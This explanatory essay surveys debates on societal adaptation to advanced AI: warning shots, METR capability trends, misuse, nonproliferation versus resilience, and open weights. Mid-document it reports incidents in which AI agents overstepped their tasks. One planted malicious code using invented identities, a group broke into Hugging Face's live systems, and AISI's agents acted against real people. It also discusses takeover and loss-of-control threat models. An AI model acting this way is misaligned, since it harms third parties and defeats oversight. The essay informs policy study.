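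Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that past threats are too unlike advanced AI for the record to carry over. In their view, developers can fix their mistakes only while an AI system is too weak to defeat humanity. Once it is powerful enough, the methods they used on the weaker system must work on the first try, and the situation differs in the most important respect because the system now has a real chance of taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch.

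Societies can sometimes succeed with only one try if they can rehearse. The year 2000 came only once, but banks could set their computers' clocks forward beforehand and see which programs failed. This worked because a program given a false date behaves just as it would on the real day. It is harder to say whether developers can rehearse for a very capable AI system, because no test can give it a real opportunity to take over.

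On the normal-technology view, there may be no single critical moment, because each system would be only somewhat more capable than the last and people would use many systems at once, with other systems monitoring them. The AI Futures Project agrees that progress will be continuous, but compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. Small steps help only if developers have time to learn from each one before taking the next. Trustworthy monitoring systems also help, because people have no defence if both the attacking and the defending AI systems are misaligned.

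### Whether warning shots would help

Warning shots might still frighten governments into acting in time. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons not to count on this.

- A superintelligence capable of winning would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any warning would have to come from a weaker system.
- People could then blame something else. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, for example, AI companies might say that the answer was a better AI for defending against pandemics.
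- Bad behaviour may get worse so gradually that each new case seems like old news.
- Even a clear warning may not lead to action. COVID-19 drew attention to the dangers of laboratory leaks, but in August 2025 research that makes viruses more dangerous still continued largely without restriction.

They also doubt that AI companies could make good use of a warning. After a fire killed three astronauts during a 1967 test of Apollo 1, NASA traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. NASA could learn from the fire because its engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it.

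Some past warning shots led to better safeguards. The Morris worm led to the creation of CERT, and the discovery of the ozone hole helped bring stricter limits on CFCs. But people often acted on ideas they already had, as when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that a warning helps only those who have prepared for it.

In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, described two real incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, using invented identities to trick a person into running it. In the other, a group of agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They took more than 17,000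 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI did not realise for several days that its own agents were responsible. Neither incident did much harm, which Easterly thinks makes them easy to dismiss.

AISI had its own incident during a test of hacking ability, when AI agents used their internet access to act against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The institute reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. It then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of the work.

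AISI's changes were quick and specific, much like the repairs NORAD made after its false alarms. It would be unfair to call them a collective shrug, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares had described humanity's response to earlier warning signs. The changes mainly limit what a misbehaving agent can reach and how long it can go unnoticed. AISI has also investigated why its agents misbehaved, but in December its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still stated that developers cannot guarantee that such systems will behave as intended.

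The break-in at Hugging Face and AISI's incident both happened during testing, when Narayanan and Kapoor expect bad systems to show their flaws. The tests did expose flaws, but the incidents reached another company's servers and members of the public, so testing was less safe than Narayanan and Kapoor assume.

### A century of change in a decade

Adaptation also depends on how much changes while people are learning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The paper estimates that available AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power to run it on. If that continued for a year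 after AI matched the effort of all human researchers, AI would be contributing about 25 times as much research effort as people. Discoveries would grow by less than that, since some experiments cannot be hurried.

To show what this might feel like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times as fast. In their version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if his brother's advisers had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. That might have meant the invasion the Joint Chiefs wanted.

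Faster technological change would be harder to manage because people would still need time to sleep, argue and hold elections. If everything sped up equally, the pace would make no difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The evidence against DDT took about twenty-five years to become persuasive. If technology moved ten times as fast but collecting evidence took just as long, regulators would face the equivalent of 250 years of new products in that time.

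Narayanan and Kapoor think the outside world limits the pace of AI progress. An AI can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently current AI learns, which could change. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected that beginners steer correctly into a bend without knowing how they do it, which suggests they are using innate abilities rather than learning unusually fast.

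The COVID-19 vaccines fit the idea of an outside limit, because testing took far longer than design and a perfect AI designer would have saved almost no time. But this limit slows defenders more than attackers. Vaccine makers have to run safety trials, which someone designing a pathogen to do harm can skip. If AI speeds up whatever can be done on a computer while trials, laws and construction stay as slow as before, some defences will fall further behind.

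### What the measurements of 2026 show

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of the pace of AI progress. It records how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimates the length of task that each model can complete with a 50% success rate. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

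The growth rate of AI time horizons, the lengths of tasks that models can complete, seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model's horizon can therefore grow tenfold within that range fairly easily, while growing from half an hour to five hours requires a much larger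 improvement.

AI models perform much worse on ordinary work than on tests. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to compare the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

| Work | Success rate | Time a person would need |
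|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks with checkable answers | 50% | Up to 27 hours |
| OpenAI's research tasks, October 2026 | 46% | 2 to 4 hours |
| OpenAI's internal work, from Naam's figures | 80% | About 12 minutes |
| Google's internal work, from Naam's figures | 80% | About 9 minutes |

Requiring a higher success rate always means shorter tasks, so the rows are not directly comparable. Naam's comparison at an 80% success rate avoids this problem. For the same models, task lengths extrapolated from test scores are 33 times those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times those seen inside Google. METR also reported weaknesses in its own update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the new evaluations designed by AI models to be useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical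 arguments.

These gaps support Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that tests exaggerate practical usefulness. But OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so the gaps do not show that progress is slow. AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's examination of Anthropic's internal evidence. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

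METR's 3.6-month doubling time measures growth in ability, not harm, so nobody can use it in the formula for how late a response can come. It does suggest how quickly a rule or a safety test might become outdated. If the trend continued, task length would grow almost fourfold in seven months, the head start that Glasswing gave defenders. It would double about thirteen times in the four years between reports from the Montreal Protocol's expert panels.

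### The closest precedent for each kind of harm

Past experience is most useful for thinking about the misuse of AI. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* treats adaptation as the usual way to deal with technologies that put powerful tools into the wrong hands. Toner doubts that governments could keep a dangerous AI capability from terrorists indefinitely, because reproducing a capability gets cheaper every year after a leading model first has it. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to monitor everyone with a large garden.

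For attacks on software, the closest precedents are the worms and the AI-found flaws of 2026. Defenders can use the same tools as attackers, repair a product once for all its users, and restore data from backups. These precedents are a poor guide if attackers want to do as much damage as possible, which the people who wrote the fastest worms did not, or if flaws appear faster than volunteers can fix them. They are an even worse guide to engineered diseases, for which COVID-19 is the better comparison, because deaths cannot be undone the way lost data can be restored. Toner herself is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil.

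An accident happens when an AI system malfunctions without anyone intending harm. NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 closely resembles the incidents of 2026, because in both cases software meant for a test reached live systems. After the Flash Crash of 2010 in financial markets, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar automatic stops for AI. Most companies also have good reason to prevent accidents, because they lose customers or licences when their products hurt people.

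NORAD's staff could find the chip that failed, but AI developers often cannot locate a fault inside a model so precisely. NORAD also had radars and satellites that did not share the fault. If millions of people and companies rely on copies of one model, the same mistake can occur everywhere at once, and a second copy is a poor check on the first. The record still gives fairly good reason to expect people to adapt to accidents, provided they can switch the system off.

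Loss of control over AI begins when societies can no longer adapt. Toner's argument explicitly excludes this case, because people have long experience of other people misusing new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. Mirror life is probably the closest match, since it too could spread without human help and leave no time to respond. Nuclear war also allows no second try, but it requires someone to launch the missiles.

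Mirror life is easier to deal with than advanced AI. It has few known benefits and few laboratories could make it, while AI companies expect enormous profits from more capable models and are already competing to build them. Mirror bacteria could evolve, but they could not work out their opponents' plans. The AI Futures Project points out that people working in computer security normally assume they know which programs they can trust. Intelligence agencies cannot assume this about their own staff, so they put great effort into looking for spies. People defending themselves against misaligned AI would have to put similar effort into checking the AI systems they used for defence.

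AI is easier to study than mirror life in one respect. Scientists cannot safely make a mirror bacterium to see what it does, but developers can examine weaker AI systems, change them and run them again. How much they can learn this way depends on whether weaker systems fail for the same reasons as stronger ones, which nobody has yet shown.

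## How to divide effort between preparing and adapting

Governments and companies have to decide what to pay for before anyone knows whether weaker AI systems fail for the same reasons as stronger ones. They can control which systems developers build and who can use them, or they can prepare hospitals, companies and public services to cope with whatever appears. Almost everyone who has written on the subject wants some of both. They disagree about which should come first, mainly because they disagree about how long restrictions would last and how many possible disasters people could recover from.

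### From a new AI system to a harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from an AI system to a harm into five steps. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. A company that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, or keeps it from the public, acts on the first or second step. Adaptation, as the paper uses the term, reduces the damage a given capability does once people have it, without changing the capability's development or spread.

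One example is a criminal who uses a general-purpose AI model to write convincing emails to a weapons company's staff, hoping to get into its computers and sell its designs to a foreign government.

| Kind of adaptation | What it tries to prevent | Measures in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The criminal sending the emails | The company makes staff names and addresses harder to find, and courts punish such attacks |
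| Defend | The emails succeeding | Staff learn to spot fake emails, software flags suspicious ones, and opening secret files requires a colleague's approval |
| Remedy | The stolen designs doing damage | The company keeps false documents among the real ones, and the government gives engineers reasons not to work for the buyer |

Bernardi and colleagues count punishment as avoidance, even though it comes after a crime, because the threat of it discourages other criminals. The remedy aimed at engineers works because a buyer often needs people with practical knowledge, as well as documents, to build a weapon.

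Restricting the AI model would do little to prevent email scams. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or for theft.

Adaptation in this sense includes preparing for threats as well as reacting to them. Many of the measures are preparation, such as a company training its staff before anyone attacks it. Bernardi and colleagues want societies to repeat a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. This can be slow, as when governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage may be permanent even if it goes unchecked only briefly.

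They also apply the scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more important decisions to AI. One remedy they propose is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from powerful positions. That could work early on, but not once people can no longer correct the systems.

### Four ways to govern a new technology

In *Resilience*, Marchant and Stevens (2017) sort ways of governing a new technology by whether they take effect before or after harm and whether they let the technology go ahead. The table lists their examples.

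| | Lets the technology go ahead | Restricts or penalises it |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm | Risk analysis: a new chemical | Precaution: genetic modification of a flu virus |
| After harm | Resilience: artificial intelligence | Liability: a crash involving a self-driving car |

In risk analysis, regulators estimate a danger from tests and reduce it to an acceptable level. Under precaution, they restrict a technology until someone shows it is safe. Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, but it fails if a company has gone bankrupt or nobody can prove what caused an injury. Resilience, which Marchant and Stevens base partly on Wildavsky's work, means going ahead with a technology while having ways to limit the damage ready. These include stockpiles, backup systems, product recalls, kill switches and laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

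Marchant and Stevens assigned AI to resilience rather than precaution because they thought the risks of superintelligence were "diffuse and distant" and did not justify giving up large benefits. Calling those risks distant was easier to defend in 2017 than it is now that AI is speeding up its own development. They accept that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible, which is why they would allow work on more contagious flu viruses only under the strictest safeguards, if at all. Someone who accepts their scheme but expects some AI systems to be that dangerous should move those systems from resilience to precaution.

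### Resilience before nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to put resilience first and reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability. Nonproliferation measures could include export controls on AI chips, licences for building powerful models or a ban on publishing model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits would not last, because many organisations know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling. Limits could also make society more fragile. If most products depended on a few permitted models, one flaw could expose them all, much as worms spread through the many computers that ran Windows. And if a leak or technical breakthrough defeated the restrictions, a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

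In their 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that restrictions tend to grow. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, so governments would have to control open-weight models, then ordinary access to capable models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They compare this to American limits on encryption software. Officials feared the software would help criminals, and the government began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The comparison favours their side because encryption is mainly defensive, unlike detailed help with making a pathogen.

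*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for restrictions. To stop terrorists, it proposes that governments track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, and that companies protect model weights from theft and block dangerous requests. It also proposes an international agreement that nobody will publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. To restrain rival governments, it proposes deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any AI project that might let another dominate it.

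Hendrycks and colleagues' argument depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. They accept that people should share a technology widely if it mostly helps defenders. A web browser that updates often can recover quickly from a newly found flaw. But a water plant may run unpatched software for years because it cannot stop operating or the software's maker has gone out of business. Similarly, an engineered pathogen could spread widely before anyone had a vaccine.

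The COVID-19 pandemic supports their argument about pathogens, since testing the vaccines took most of a year. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that terrorists would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can control those instead of the AI. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening would also protect people from attackers who do not use AI, but it is reliable only if nearly every supplier does it.

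Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience has a political disadvantage. It requires legislatures, agencies, companies and local services to work together, which the US government does badly, while a president acting alone can restrict a handful of AI companies. Resilience may therefore be harder for a government to carry out, even if it is the better policy.

### How much time a restriction buys

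Toner criticised Hendrycks and colleagues for trying to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely. But they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" to misuse, and they want governments to use the time it gives them to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long restrictions can work and how intrusive they should become.

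Toner wants to make the most of each adaptation buffer, the period before a new capability becomes widely available. To lengthen it, she suggests that developers delay the wide release of new capabilities and that researchers get better at forecasting them so that preparation starts sooner. AI companies already run trials that compare how well people do dangerous biological tasks with and without a model's help.

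She also distinguishes between restricting the most advanced systems and restricting a fixed level of ability. Export controls may limit how many organisations can build the huge computing clusters that the most advanced models need. But they can't stop someone from running an older model on eight chips, and a terrorist may not need a more advanced one.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, models people who acquire an AI capability when it is worth more to them than it costs. As the cost falls, more people want it, and the authorities have more people to watch. Controls can therefore weaken even if the government never relaxes them. Measures that raise the cost, such as export controls, delay this for a limited time.

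A rough calculation shows how limited. According to estimates that Bernardi and colleagues cite, training OpenAI's GPT-3 model in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for about a tenth as much. If costs keep falling at that rate, a restriction that multiplies the cost by *k* delays a buyer with a fixed budget by:

2 years × log₁₀(*k*)

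A restriction that doubles the cost of a capability delays it by about seven months, roughly as long as the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders. Making the capability ten times as expensive delays it by two years, and a five-year delay would have to make it more than 300 times as expensive. If someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, the delay ends at once because the cost of training one no longer matters.

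Sytsma thinks governments can extend the period with enforcement methods that don't become much more expensive as the number of people to watch grows, and should use the time to build defences around whatever else an attacker needs, because those things may stay scarce after the models have become common. Kapoor and Narayanan take a similar position on DNA orders, though they start from a dislike of restrictions rather than from the economics of restrictions, as Sytsma does.

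### An example with invented numbers

The best use of money also depends on how many disasters would be final, meaning that people could not recover from them. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening. It costs 1 unit if people can recover from it and 100 units if it is final. One programme improves the response, which halves the cost of a recoverable disaster but does nothing about a final one. Another programme, which costs the same, reduces the chance of any disaster by a quarter. If *f* is the share of disasters that are final, the expected loss without either programme is:

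0.1 × [(1 − *f*) × 1 + *f* × 100]

| Share of disasters that are final | Expected loss with neither programme | Reduction from better response | Reduction from prevention | Reduction from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 50% | 25% | 63% |
| 1% | 0.199 | 25% | 25% | 44% |
| 10% | 1.090 | 4% | 25% | 28% |

If no disaster is final, better response is twice as good as prevention. If one disaster in a hundred is final, the two programmes are about equally good, and if one in ten is, prevention is six times as good. If a final disaster did 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the programmes would be equally good when only one disaster in a thousand was final.

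The result also depends on how well each programme works. If restrictions on AI reduced the chance of disaster by only 4%, prevention would be no better than response even when 10% of disasters were final. A good response might also make some otherwise final disasters recoverable. If it did so for a tenth of them, its benefit in the bottom row would rise from 4% to about 13%.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. They doubt the probabilities, and they argue that nobody can reliably estimate the benefits people lose when governments restrict AI, or quantify the wrong of limiting someone's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people reject. They prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

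The example partly supports them, since the best choice changes as *f* goes from 0.1% to 10%, and nobody can measure *f* for AI that precisely. But a government that skips the calculation still has to make a judgement. If it spends everything on response, it is acting as if final disasters were very rare.

### Broad capacity and targeted work

Money for preparedness can go to general strengths, such as good schools and public health services, or to preparing for a specific danger. The philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguished broad from targeted ways of influencing the distant future in his thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He compared them in a talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013).

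The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* quotes Beckstead's example of someone in 1500 who reads a novel that describes a telephone and wants people in the future to communicate quickly over long distances. Designing a telephone would be pointless, because this person knows nothing about how one might work. They would do more good by becoming a teacher or opposing political and religious threats to science.

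The philosopher Toby Ord replied that earlier centuries are a poor guide, because most of the risk to humanity's survival now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, which people today can work on directly. Ord also argued that broad work already gets tens of thousands of times as much money as targeted work, so even someone who thinks broad work is generally better could do more good by adding to targeted work.

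The historical cases support both general and targeted work. General cancer research sped up the response to HIV, while the year 2000 repairs were entirely targeted. The important difference was how much people knew about the danger beforehand. AI developers know far more about their systems than Beckstead's reader knew about telephones, but a defence designed for one model may be out of date within a year. Targeted work is therefore most promising where what needs protecting changes slowly, such as the supply of DNA or the software in a power station.

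### Measures that both sides support

Narayanan and Kapoor list policies they think would help whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or a superintelligence. These policies include early warning systems, defences against known risks, reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and rules that make AI companies disclose more. Bernardi and colleagues recommend several of the same measures. Hendrycks and colleagues want government agencies and AI companies to share information about threats and security incidents.

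This agreement seems fairly broad. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made societal resilience its fourth main area, alongside assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. They did so because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. They also think that even competing companies and countries would benefit from sharing reports of AI incidents, just as competing aircraft manufacturers benefit from sharing accident data.

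More research would not solve every problem. The Singapore Consensus concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but companies had too little incentive to use them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, groups resilience measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Against a computer attack, for example, a hospital can require a second proof of identity at login, isolate infected machines while backup systems keep essential services running, and restore its files from copies stored offline. It can then report the attack to help others prepare.

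A strong defence may depend on a weak one elsewhere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work.

The safety report found little concrete evidence about how well most of these measures work against AI risks. Many come from other fields, and their effectiveness may vary by country. In 2025 Milan Gandhi and colleagues proposed a Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, a set of indicators of how vulnerable a country is to harm from AI and how well it could cope and adapt. A government could use these indicators to find where it is weakest, but, like the Global Health Security Index, they may not predict how well its leaders will act.

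Funding is also small. The commitments that Bengio, Clare and colleagues list include these:

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion pledged | Several causes, including technical solutions to AI resilience |
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects |
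| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Protecting systems that society depends on |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Labelling AI-made media, and public education |

Apart from the OpenAI Foundation's pledge, these come to less than $70 million, about 0.2% of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. That pledge is far larger than the rest combined, but only part of it will go to resilience, and it doesn't show how much has been spent. For comparison, Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adapting to climate change. One reason for the shortage is that everyone benefits from a more resilient society, so no single company gains enough to justify paying for it.

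### Slowing AI development in 2026

Some people inside the AI industry want more time as well as better defences. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This would be a form of preparation, because the tools would let governments slow AI development later if they chose to.

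In November, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment while smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

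*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A small effect is plausible, because the delay doesn't slow Anthropic's rivals and only partly slows its own research. The estimate leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves during the delay. If the company finds and repairs a serious security weakness, the delay could be much more valuable than a postponement of two or three days.

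A rule that applied to every leading developer would have a larger effect. Amodei proposed legislation that might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even that delay would probably be too short for a government to repair old infrastructure, but outside experts could use the time to test the model.

### The dispute over open models

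Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of a measure that reduces one danger but increases another. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open releases because they increase competition, give more defenders access to AI and let independent researchers study it. They accept that these releases could also make a superintelligence harder to control. Restrictions might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build one.

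They doubt that a compromise would work and recommend cautiously promoting openness for now, while being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But nobody can recall published weights, so a government that changed course could stop only later releases. Collingridge preferred decisions that people can reverse, which favours delaying release when a model might be very dangerous, since the developer can still publish it later.

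Delay also means that small organisations may have to defend themselves with worse tools and that outside researchers have less to study. These drawbacks are probably modest if the delay is short. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the ability measured.

They also want researchers to test open models before release by deliberately retraining them to do harm, as an attacker might. Developers could then release only the models that remained harmless. This would reassure people who worry mainly about pathogens or computer attacks, because testers know roughly what to look for. It would do less to reassure people who fear a loss of control, since a model might pass every test for misuse and still help someone build a more capable system that nobody can correct.
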